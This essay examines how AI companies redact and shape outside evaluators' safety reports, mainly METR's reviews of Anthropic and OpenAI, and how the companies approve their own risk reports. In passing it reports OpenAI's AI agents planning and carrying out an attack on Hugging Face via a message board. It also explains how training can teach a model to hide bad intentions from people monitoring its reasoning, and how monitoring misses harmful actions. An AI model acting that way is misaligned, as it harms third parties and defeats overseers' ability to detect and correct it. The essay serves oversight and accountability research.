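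METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those cuts in the text. METR's statement about material redactions can therefore be true even if the companies cut a lot of supporting detail.

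METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

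### How a report can change without an edit

Suppose an evaluator examining the invented company from the network-intrusion tests hears in an interview that staff knew about a broken safeguard for two months before they fixed it. An internal message seems to confirm this, but someone could read it another way. The evaluator considers including the claim in its report, which the company will read and may object to. Under terms like METR's, the company could withdraw from the exercise, along with all its non-public information. The safeguard now works, the claim isn't essential to the conclusion, and the evaluator leaves it out.

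The company has not asked for anything. A reader who compared the draft with the published report would find no deletion, and the evaluator could accurately say that the company redacted nothing important. Even company insiders might not know that the evaluator had considered the claim.

Careful authors often drop weak and marginal claims, and METR's two reasons for doing so are sound. But applying them more strictly to unfavourable claims than to favourable ones would skew a report. Suppose an evaluator has 20 borderline claims, ten favourable to the company and ten unfavourable, all equally well supported. If it keeps all the favourable ones and drops six of the unfavourable ones, readers will see ten points in the company's favour and four against. They would get too favourable an impression of the company even if every published sentence were true. METR does not mention holding back any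 favourable claims, so it is unclear whether it applied the same standard to them.

The companies' option to leave makes this more likely. Losing one of four companies would damage a report far more than losing a paragraph, so an evaluator has good reason to give up the paragraph before anyone threatens to leave. METR also hoped to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and would need the companies to agree again.

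The lack of comparisons has a similar cause. A company is less likely to volunteer for an exercise that could publicly rank it last, so METR's approach may have persuaded more companies to take part. But it may also have made the report less useful to legislators deciding whether to act on one company's practices and to customers choosing between two companies, because both need to know how companies compare.

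### Two exercises inside companies

In March 2026 a METR staff member finished three weeks of work inside Anthropic on the company's internal monitoring of AI agents. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic received the resulting 26-page report and that some METR staff received a redacted version. Anthropic therefore saw more of the report than most METR staff did. METR announced the exercise publicly in March and first discussed some of the findings in the May report on the four companies.

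This is consistent with METR's general policy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Such rules make leaks less likely and may persuade companies to share more, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to check a report against its evidence or to object if its author agrees too readily to cut something.

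A second exercise, in the summer, has a much fuller public record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI accepted from the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information.

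The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They eventually spent six days there over three visits, and OpenAI read several drafts along the way.

| Draft sent to OpenAI | OpenAI's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Feedback on 2 August | A revised draft that evening and a second visit on 5 and 6 August |
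| 7 August | Feedback and redactions on 12 August | A revised draft on 13 August and a third visit on 15 and 16 August |
| 19 August | Feedback and redactions on 20 August | A revised draft on 21 August |
| 21 August | Redactions and final edits on 24 August | Publication on 26 August |

Caveats in the drafts led to both return visits. In the first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had put together the data. OpenAI invited them back to clear this up. In the next full draft, they warned that their roughly 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and reasoned, covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the investigators' check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent, and supplied about 1,200 more, some of which the investigators already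 had. By the end, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board used to plan the attack.

OpenAI's response to a draft report is a good argument for letting a company read drafts. The company learned which gaps the published report would mention and provided data to fill most of them. It would have had less reason to do so if the evaluator had softened the caveats to please it.

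The private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the authors paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. The redaction is unusually transparent because readers can see where the wording is not the agent's own.

OpenAI also redacted the authors' reasons for lowering an estimate, and this cut is harder to work around. The authors calculated that 7.5 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' workspaces had been reset, but they thought the true figure was 3 to 4 percent. Readers cannot evaluate that adjustment, but they do have an independent check on the result, because the authors also traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and got a consistent answer.

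OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that, in response, they had corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, although a right to redact does not include a right to set the tone. METR had said that OpenAI's review had not changed the tone of its GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reports. Perhaps OpenAI commented more heavily this time, or perhaps the authors were more candid about a kind of influence that METR had not counted before. The changes may well have improved the report, since a company can point out that a sentence overstates the evidence. Without the drafts, readers cannot tell whether the changes made the report more favorable to OpenAI.

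OpenAI used the investigation to prepare its own report on the attack, which came out the same day, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand.

The authors also knew that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They wrote that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims. The concern goes beyond METR's own access, because the public could end up knowing less if a harsh report led companies to investigate later incidents alone. But nobody can say how large the future benefit of softening a report is, while any softening left readers of the August report less well informed straight away.

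### Other evaluators

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out general policies and does not describe a company's edits to a particular report. Apollo declines work that would lead to misrepresentation of its research. It also redacts sensitive information from its own publications and starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, so staff must justify sharing more. A gap in an Apollo report may therefore be Apollo's own decision, so a materiality statement would be more useful if it identified who made each cut.

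SecureBio's rule on redactions is also a policy, so it doesn't show how often a company has tried to get around it. Transluce has promised a list of refused requests, which would be closer to a record of actual cases, but its assessment was only due to start in early December 2026.

### How far to trust these disclosures

METR's admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances. An evaluator benefits from telling readers that a company did not influence its conclusions, but it has no obvious reason to admit holding back unflattering claims, since that makes it look less independent. The admissions may still be incomplete, because an author used to avoiding trouble with a company might not notice every sentence that this habit has changed.

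METR's reassurance that OpenAI's review changed nothing important in the GPT-5.6 Sol report is also weakened by OpenAI's right to approve the report, including the footnote containing that reassurance. If OpenAI had insisted on softer conclusions, it could have tried to stop METR from saying so. But in the same footnote, METR told readers that OpenAI could have blocked its conclusions and told them not to treat the evaluation as oversight. A company determined to make the review look harmless would probably have asked METR to remove those sentences.

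METR depends on companies for access but has still criticised them. In May 2026 it wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Five months later Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, so at least one company tolerated published criticism of its reasoning. It is still unknown whether Anthropic would tolerate a finding that its models were too dangerous to use.

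All of this evidence comes from working relationships that lasted. An evaluator that refused a cut to its report and lost its access might be unable to say so, especially under a contract like the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpt, which made its terms confidential. The public record could therefore contain many acceptable edits and few of the worst ones, even if bad ones were common.

### The dispute over METR's independence

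In September 2026, SE Gyges argued against METR as a check on Anthropic, partly because of social ties to AI company staff that METR had itself disclosed. METR's finances are more separate from the companies than its social ties are. METR refuses payment for its assessments, and says it has never taken funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months from other sources.

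Unlike METR, Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates for a fair market rate, because it believes a lasting evaluation industry needs to be paid for its work. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, but an evaluator paid by a company could still lose the next contract after an unwelcome report, a problem METR does not have.

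METR accepted free model use worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation alone. The investigators used it to analyse OpenAI's data, so it was closer to a research expense than a fee. Without it, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do much less analysis.

Refusing payment doesn't address the influence of friendships. Readers who are told about a friendship can be more careful, but they still can't tell which sentences, if any, it softened. The risk is greatest where a report depends on private judgement. Friendship can have little effect on a published test score that others can try to reproduce, but it could more easily affect a decision about whether a redaction was important enough to mention. METR made many such decisions in its four-company report.

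Ties to a company do not always make someone sympathetic to it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, relaying a report by WIRED, names Tom Cunningham as one of the employees who left OpenAI in a dispute over its reluctance to publish negative findings. He now works at METR. Former employees also know how a company works and which questions to ask, and an evaluator that hired nobody with such ties would struggle to find qualified staff.

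Gyges's point about social ties is a good reason to want a second opinion on METR's judgement calls, but it does not show that METR's findings are wrong or that METR should stop evaluating companies. His broader conclusion is fairly close to METR's own position. METR said in 2024 that its work was not meaningful oversight, and in 2026 that neither its four-company pilot nor its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation provided robust accountability. They disagree mainly about whether METR can take on the larger role that Anthropic offered it in the autumn.

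A useful test would be to compare how METR writes about the same company with and without that company's cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developers, all American companies, and the other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models. None of the 15 shows how METR would write about OpenAI or Anthropic if it did not need their help.

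## Public reports compared with their confidential versions

METR's notes on its own reports describe changes to drafts the public has never seen. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are stronger evidence, because METR read confidential versions and could tell the public, within limits, how the published versions differed.

Very few people can do that. Company staff may know both versions but generally can't discuss the confidential one. In the invented case of the network-intrusion tests, someone who had read the full report could help the board member without revealing the 40 percent figure, just by saying that the missing number was above the company's threshold.

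The clearest comparisons all involve Anthropic and METR, so they are a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google edits its reports. They also expose Anthropic to criticism that a company can avoid by never letting an outsider compare the public and confidential versions of a report.

### The 2025 sabotage report

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of its pilot sabotage report, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act against their developers' intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The draft showed the passages Anthropic planned to redact and the proposed replacement text. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential.

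METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, and whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's. It also considers whether any missing passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. Anthropic removed technical details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. It marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed that there were no unmarked cuts. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that the removed material fitted those reasons. METR thought that publishing the material would have done little for transparency or safety, and in some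 cases might have done harm.

METR did find some of the missing material important. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to be very effective at sabotage, in part by claiming that it was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic supported this claim with an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", meaning the computation a developer would need to reach a given performance if its algorithms never improved. METR accepted that the estimate should stay secret but recommended that the public version summarise what was missing. Anthropic then added that it had shared the estimate with METR, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

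METR relied on the redacted information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. It trusted Anthropic's compute estimate, which it could not directly verify, so readers had to trust both organizations about that figure.

The review also corrected a mistake that comparing the redacted and unredacted drafts would not have caught. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, giving people who monitor its reasoning false confidence. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

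By the last version, METR's list of significant problems had shrunk from six to three and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic had addressed points METR raised. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement before publication and made no changes to it.

This was a very easy case for a redaction review because the cuts were few, the models were not very capable by later standards, and METR agreed with the conclusion. It shows that a company can mark its cuts and let an outsider judge them without revealing its secrets. It is much less clear whether the same procedure would work for a report with an unwelcome conclusion.

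### Evidence that never enters the report

A company can leave evidence out of a report without marking a redaction. METR encountered this in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the section relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the company's models, and the report only summarized the results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more.

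The missing detail mattered at least for the survey, because someone with only a one-line summary of the results could not have spotted most of the problems METR saw. METR thought the results Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

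A company may also change a confidential draft between an evaluator's approval and publication. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered the version of 11 February and a revision METR received on 3 March. METR expected the public version to resemble that revision in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised to update its review if changes in the published text affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could cite an evaluator's approval for a text the evaluator had never read.

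### Less than two, or about two

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. The worry is that models will help build their successors so quickly that safety work and regulation can't keep up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for reaching the threshold. First, overall capabilities must be progressing, or Anthropic must expect them to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

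Whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research matters a great deal in the company's reports on AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems. Anthropic also acknowledged in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

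The confidential version expressed less certainty than the public one that the speed-up was below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the confidential version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

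Both descriptions fit 1.97, but they differ greatly in which other values they allow. For several possible speed-ups, the table shows how many months of progress at the old pace a company would make in a year.

| Speed-up | Progress in one year, in months at the old pace | Fits "less than two" | Fits "about two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13.2 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 | 18.0 | Yes | No |
| 1.97 | 23.6 | Yes | Yes |
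| 2.1 | 25.2 | No | Yes |

A board member who reads "less than two" can't tell whether AI has added one month of progress a year or nearly twelve, and would naturally conclude that the company is below its threshold and the question can wait until the next report. A board member who reads "about two" learns that the company is at the threshold, within measurement error, and would probably ask how large that error is and what the company will do if the true figure is higher. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress a year at the old pace, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely.

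Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high makes the public wording somewhat more defensible. Suppose the central estimate was 1.97 and the company's researchers thought there was a 60 percent chance that the true figure was lower. That leaves a 40 percent chance that it was higher than 1.97, and only a slightly smaller chance that it was higher than two. "Not yet" fairly reports their best guess, but it gives readers a poor idea of how likely the researchers thought it was that the company had crossed the threshold.

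The public version did contain a warning. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as writing that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that the company's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that further improvement barely shows. A careful reader could have inferred that the claim was less certain than it looked, but not whether the estimate was 1.3 or 1.97, so the warning did not make up for the missing number.

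Secrecy isn't a convincing reason for the wording. The public sentence already gave rivals an upper limit on the speed-up, and changing "not yet by a factor of 2" to "about a factor of 2" would have taught them nothing about how to train a model. Even so, comparing the two texts can't show why they differ, or that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. Someone may have rounded a complicated estimate into a simple sentence, applied a general rule against publishing internal measurements, or preferred not to announce that the company was at its own threshold.

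METR gave its verdict on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its "early warning threshold". The public wording therefore did little to distort the conclusion about immediate danger. It did affect the conclusion about whether the warning should have been triggered, which matters because a warning is most useful before the danger is high.

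In the same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. The filing shows that the company could describe itself as close to the threshold without revealing anything a competitor could use. It doesn't prove that the August wording was wrong when Anthropic published it, because newer models had arrived since then.

### Agreement on a low risk of misalignment

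The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's opinion of that section, based on the confidential version. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. It thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe.

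This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears. Good training and close monitoring by the company may also keep a more capable successor safe, but if a model is safe because it can't yet carry out a complicated plan, each improvement in capability weakens the case for calling the risk low. A customer who saw only that METR agreed with the rating would probably expect the rating to hold for longer than METR's reasons support.

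Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, which would make the absence of alarming results weak evidence that the risk was low.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In a hypothetical case, a reader of the public version might believe that monitoring catches 95 of every 100 harmful actions, while the omitted examples would lower that estimate to 80. The estimated number of harmful actions getting through would then rise from 5 to 20, four times as many. The risk might still be "low" if the model rarely attempts anything harmful, but the reader would have much less reason to rely on the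 monitoring.

It is reasonable to keep examples of weak monitoring secret, but marking a redaction does not show readers whether the missing text would make them more or less worried. METR's comment gave readers that information without the details, which was possible only because METR had read the examples and could mention their effect.

Anthropic had more power over this review than over METR's later work. It could veto publication and redact any part of the text because it had engaged the reviewers before announcing its new terms in October. It redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made small wording changes and clarifications, along with some improvements in method, but changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic allowed publication of a review in which METR called the company's evidence inadequate. However, the review supported the rating itself, so Anthropic never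 had to decide whether to block a finding that the risk was high.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the confidential risk report. They could therefore find evidence Anthropic had left out of the public version, but not evidence it had left out of both versions.

### The November assessment of research speed

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, so METR did not depend on Anthropic's own write-up for its next assessment. METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. Its confidential report was about 100 pages long.

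According to the published conclusion of 5 November, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Their subjective estimate was that AI now accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

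METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that it could not clearly describe some of the cuts without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

The main evidence left in public is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR changed an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives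 fitted the data about equally well.

The lower end of that range, 1.1, would mean that hardly anything had changed, and a sceptical legislator could cite it as a reason not to act on a claim of two. METR had seen other evidence of acceleration that could answer this objection, but Anthropic had cut much of it from the public version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public information alone could suggest a smaller speed-up. He takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to publish.

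Removing evidence can weaken a conclusion even if nobody rewrites it. The redactions left METR's estimate of "about twice as fast" unchanged, but the public has less reason to believe it than METR did. A rule that protects only an evaluator's conclusions would not have prevented this.

The missing evidence also concerns the cause of the speed-up, which is the other condition in Anthropic's policy. On a simple reading of METR's figures, the company's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, so without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. If AI accounted for only 30 percent, the pace without it would be 1.7 times the old one, and something else would explain most of the increase. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, observes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking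 that AI is now the main cause. She concludes from the public text that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but she has to rely on her colleagues' judgment about the cause.

Cotra does a rough check with the remaining figures. Progress in capabilities comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If algorithms alone account for a doubling of overall progress, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, and with no extra computing power the work needed grows with the square of the speedup, to four to nine times as much. She raises the figure to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first.

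Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack, METR treated the results as very loose evidence, and Cotra herself says that a much larger or smaller figure is plausible. The calculation shows that METR's conclusion is consistent with what staff reported, but it can't replace the evidence that METR saw.

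METR also found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This makes the finding especially hard to judge, because failing to find a bottleneck is good evidence only if the search was thorough. Without the analysis, outsiders can't tell how closely METR examined, for example, the supply of computing power for experiments.

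METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The full data would not have settled the matter for everyone, because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain how to combine it. The METR team did not all agree about the speed-up. When experts with all the evidence disagree, outsiders have more reason to want to see it, because a second group might reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

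Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argued on X that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

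This argument has some merit apart from the company's own interest. METR was investigating whether AI development is speeding up dangerously, and publishing methods for speeding it up would make that problem worse. That is a good reason to withhold training metrics. It is a weaker reason to withhold METR's explanation of why it thinks AI is the main cause, though that explanation may well have depended on the same metrics. Because the details are secret, the public can't check whether Anthropic cut only what its reason required.

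It is also unclear what else Anthropic might have wanted. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell its shares to the public when METR published. Evidence of rapid progress could both attract investors and alarm regulators, so the timing suggests no single motive for hiding it. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company, whose chief executive had called two months earlier for the industry to slow down.

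Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, although it could have vetoed it, but made heavy cuts to the November review, over which it had no veto. The most likely explanation is that the November team had seen far more of what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. If so, giving reviewers deeper access will tend to make their conclusions better informed but harder for the public to check.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. If Congress kept the report confidential, legislators could weigh the evidence on bottlenecks and causes without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

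## How companies write and approve their own safety reports

Anthropic's staff had drafted its August report and its executives had approved it before METR compared the two versions. Outsiders rarely see this drafting and approval, but they can read the companies' safety frameworks, which are public policies on how a company tests its models and decides whether to release them. The frameworks identify who approves a risk assessment, and sometimes what that person reads. They contain much less about who approves a system card.

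### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a release decision starts with automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. A separate Safeguards Report covers how well the model's protections work and how much risk remains. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or recommend deeper testing. It can also ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence.

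The advisers therefore work mainly from compiled reports. In the invented case of the network-intrusion tests, they would see the 40 percent score but might not learn that the testers thought the model's token budget was too small, unless whoever compiled the report considered that noteworthy. The framework doesn't name the team that compiles the reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

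The advisers only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints them for one-year terms and makes the final decision, with or without their advice. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI has a reason for this rule, since a group that could delay a release indefinitely would in effect control it. But an adviser who thinks a report understates a risk has to persuade the same executive who decides on reappointments.

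The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These are strong powers, but the framework doesn't entitle the committee to every Capabilities Report automatically, so its members may need to know already that a report is worth requesting. On paper, they have a stronger right to Transluce's unredacted findings than to the results of OpenAI's own tests. Other employees can request a summary of the results and of the advisers' recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

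In May 2026, OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this policy, the company records its risk assessment in a formal model report and publishes details in system cards or other documents when a model launches. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee the process for EU purposes. Neither policy identifies the person who signs a system card. OpenAI may also redact or summarise its public results "where necessary", for reasons that include but are not limited to intellectual property and safety.

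OpenAI may soon replace its 2025 framework. It was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was still using the 2025 framework on 1 September, when it published the unwelcome finding in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time.

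### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure, but only for risk reports. The version in force since July was still current in early December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page. Anthropic's subject experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

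After approving a report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. The Trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. Its trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic's directors have a right to see more of the text than OpenAI's directors do, but they get it after the executives have decided. The internal comments may be the most useful part. For example, if an expert had objected in writing to the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" in the August report and the executives had kept it, the directors and trustees would have received the objection too.

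The board and the Trust must approve a report beforehand only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. The exception makes sense because executives under competitive pressure have an obvious reason to find this argument convincing.

Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted one with all staff with regular clearance. The policy allows redactions in the public version for reasons that include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason for it.

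An external review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not properly judge its conclusions from the public version. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, based on whether the model has crossed the threshold for automated research. This makes the dispute over "less than two" more important, because Anthropic can redact heavily without a compulsory review as long as it concludes that the speed-up is below two. The executives who approve that conclusion would themselves face the review.

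Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to an entry Anthropic made in the policy's public log in May (Anthropic, 2026). These reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. METR had less freedom in its October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

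External reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to respond, so their comments would usually come too late to affect the original decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board's review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model may well be good at spotting gaps in an argument, but Claude was also the subject of the assessment, and its approval would be worth very little if it were misaligned.

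The Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions based on the risk assessment, but the policy's procedures do not cover who approves the text of a system card.

### Google DeepMind

Google's arrangements are harder to describe in the same detail. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the company's framework, with more categories of risk and a revised assessment process. Google updated the announcement in April 2026. The previous version of the framework, from February 2025, named three bodies that might approve the plan for a model that reached a warning threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council.

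The Responsibility and Safety Council seems to matter most for releases. Google said in its 2025 Gemini model cards (its name for system cards) that the council reviews safety test data and makes release decisions. If so, the council has more formal power than OpenAI's advisers, who can only recommend. It is less clear how much of the data its members read, who approves the wording of a card, and what reaches the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

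The table compares the three companies. A dash means there is no confirmed answer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the risk assessment | Staff; team not named | Subject experts | — |
| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group, from compiled reports | Colleagues and usually some outsiders | Responsibility and Safety Council, from test data |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsibility and Safety Council, according to 2025 model cards |
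| What the board sees | Reports it asks for | Full report and internal comments, usually after approval | — |
| What other staff see | A summary on request | Full report for at least 200; lightly redacted for staff with regular clearance | — |
| Who signs the system card | — | — | — |

The last row shows the most important gap for anyone outside the companies, because a system card usually accompanies a release. An employee who wanted to challenge a sentence in one could not tell from these policies who had the authority to change it.

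### How outside findings enter a company's card

A company can quote an evaluator in its card, summarise the evaluator's work, or link to a separate report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator and sometimes writes its own summary, which it shows to the evaluator before release. OpenAI's approval rule covers pre-release results but not independent tests of public models, so an evaluator is least free to publish when its findings could still affect the release.

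Showing the summary to the evaluator helps catch mistakes. The evaluator can object to a misleading sentence, but OpenAI can keep it in.

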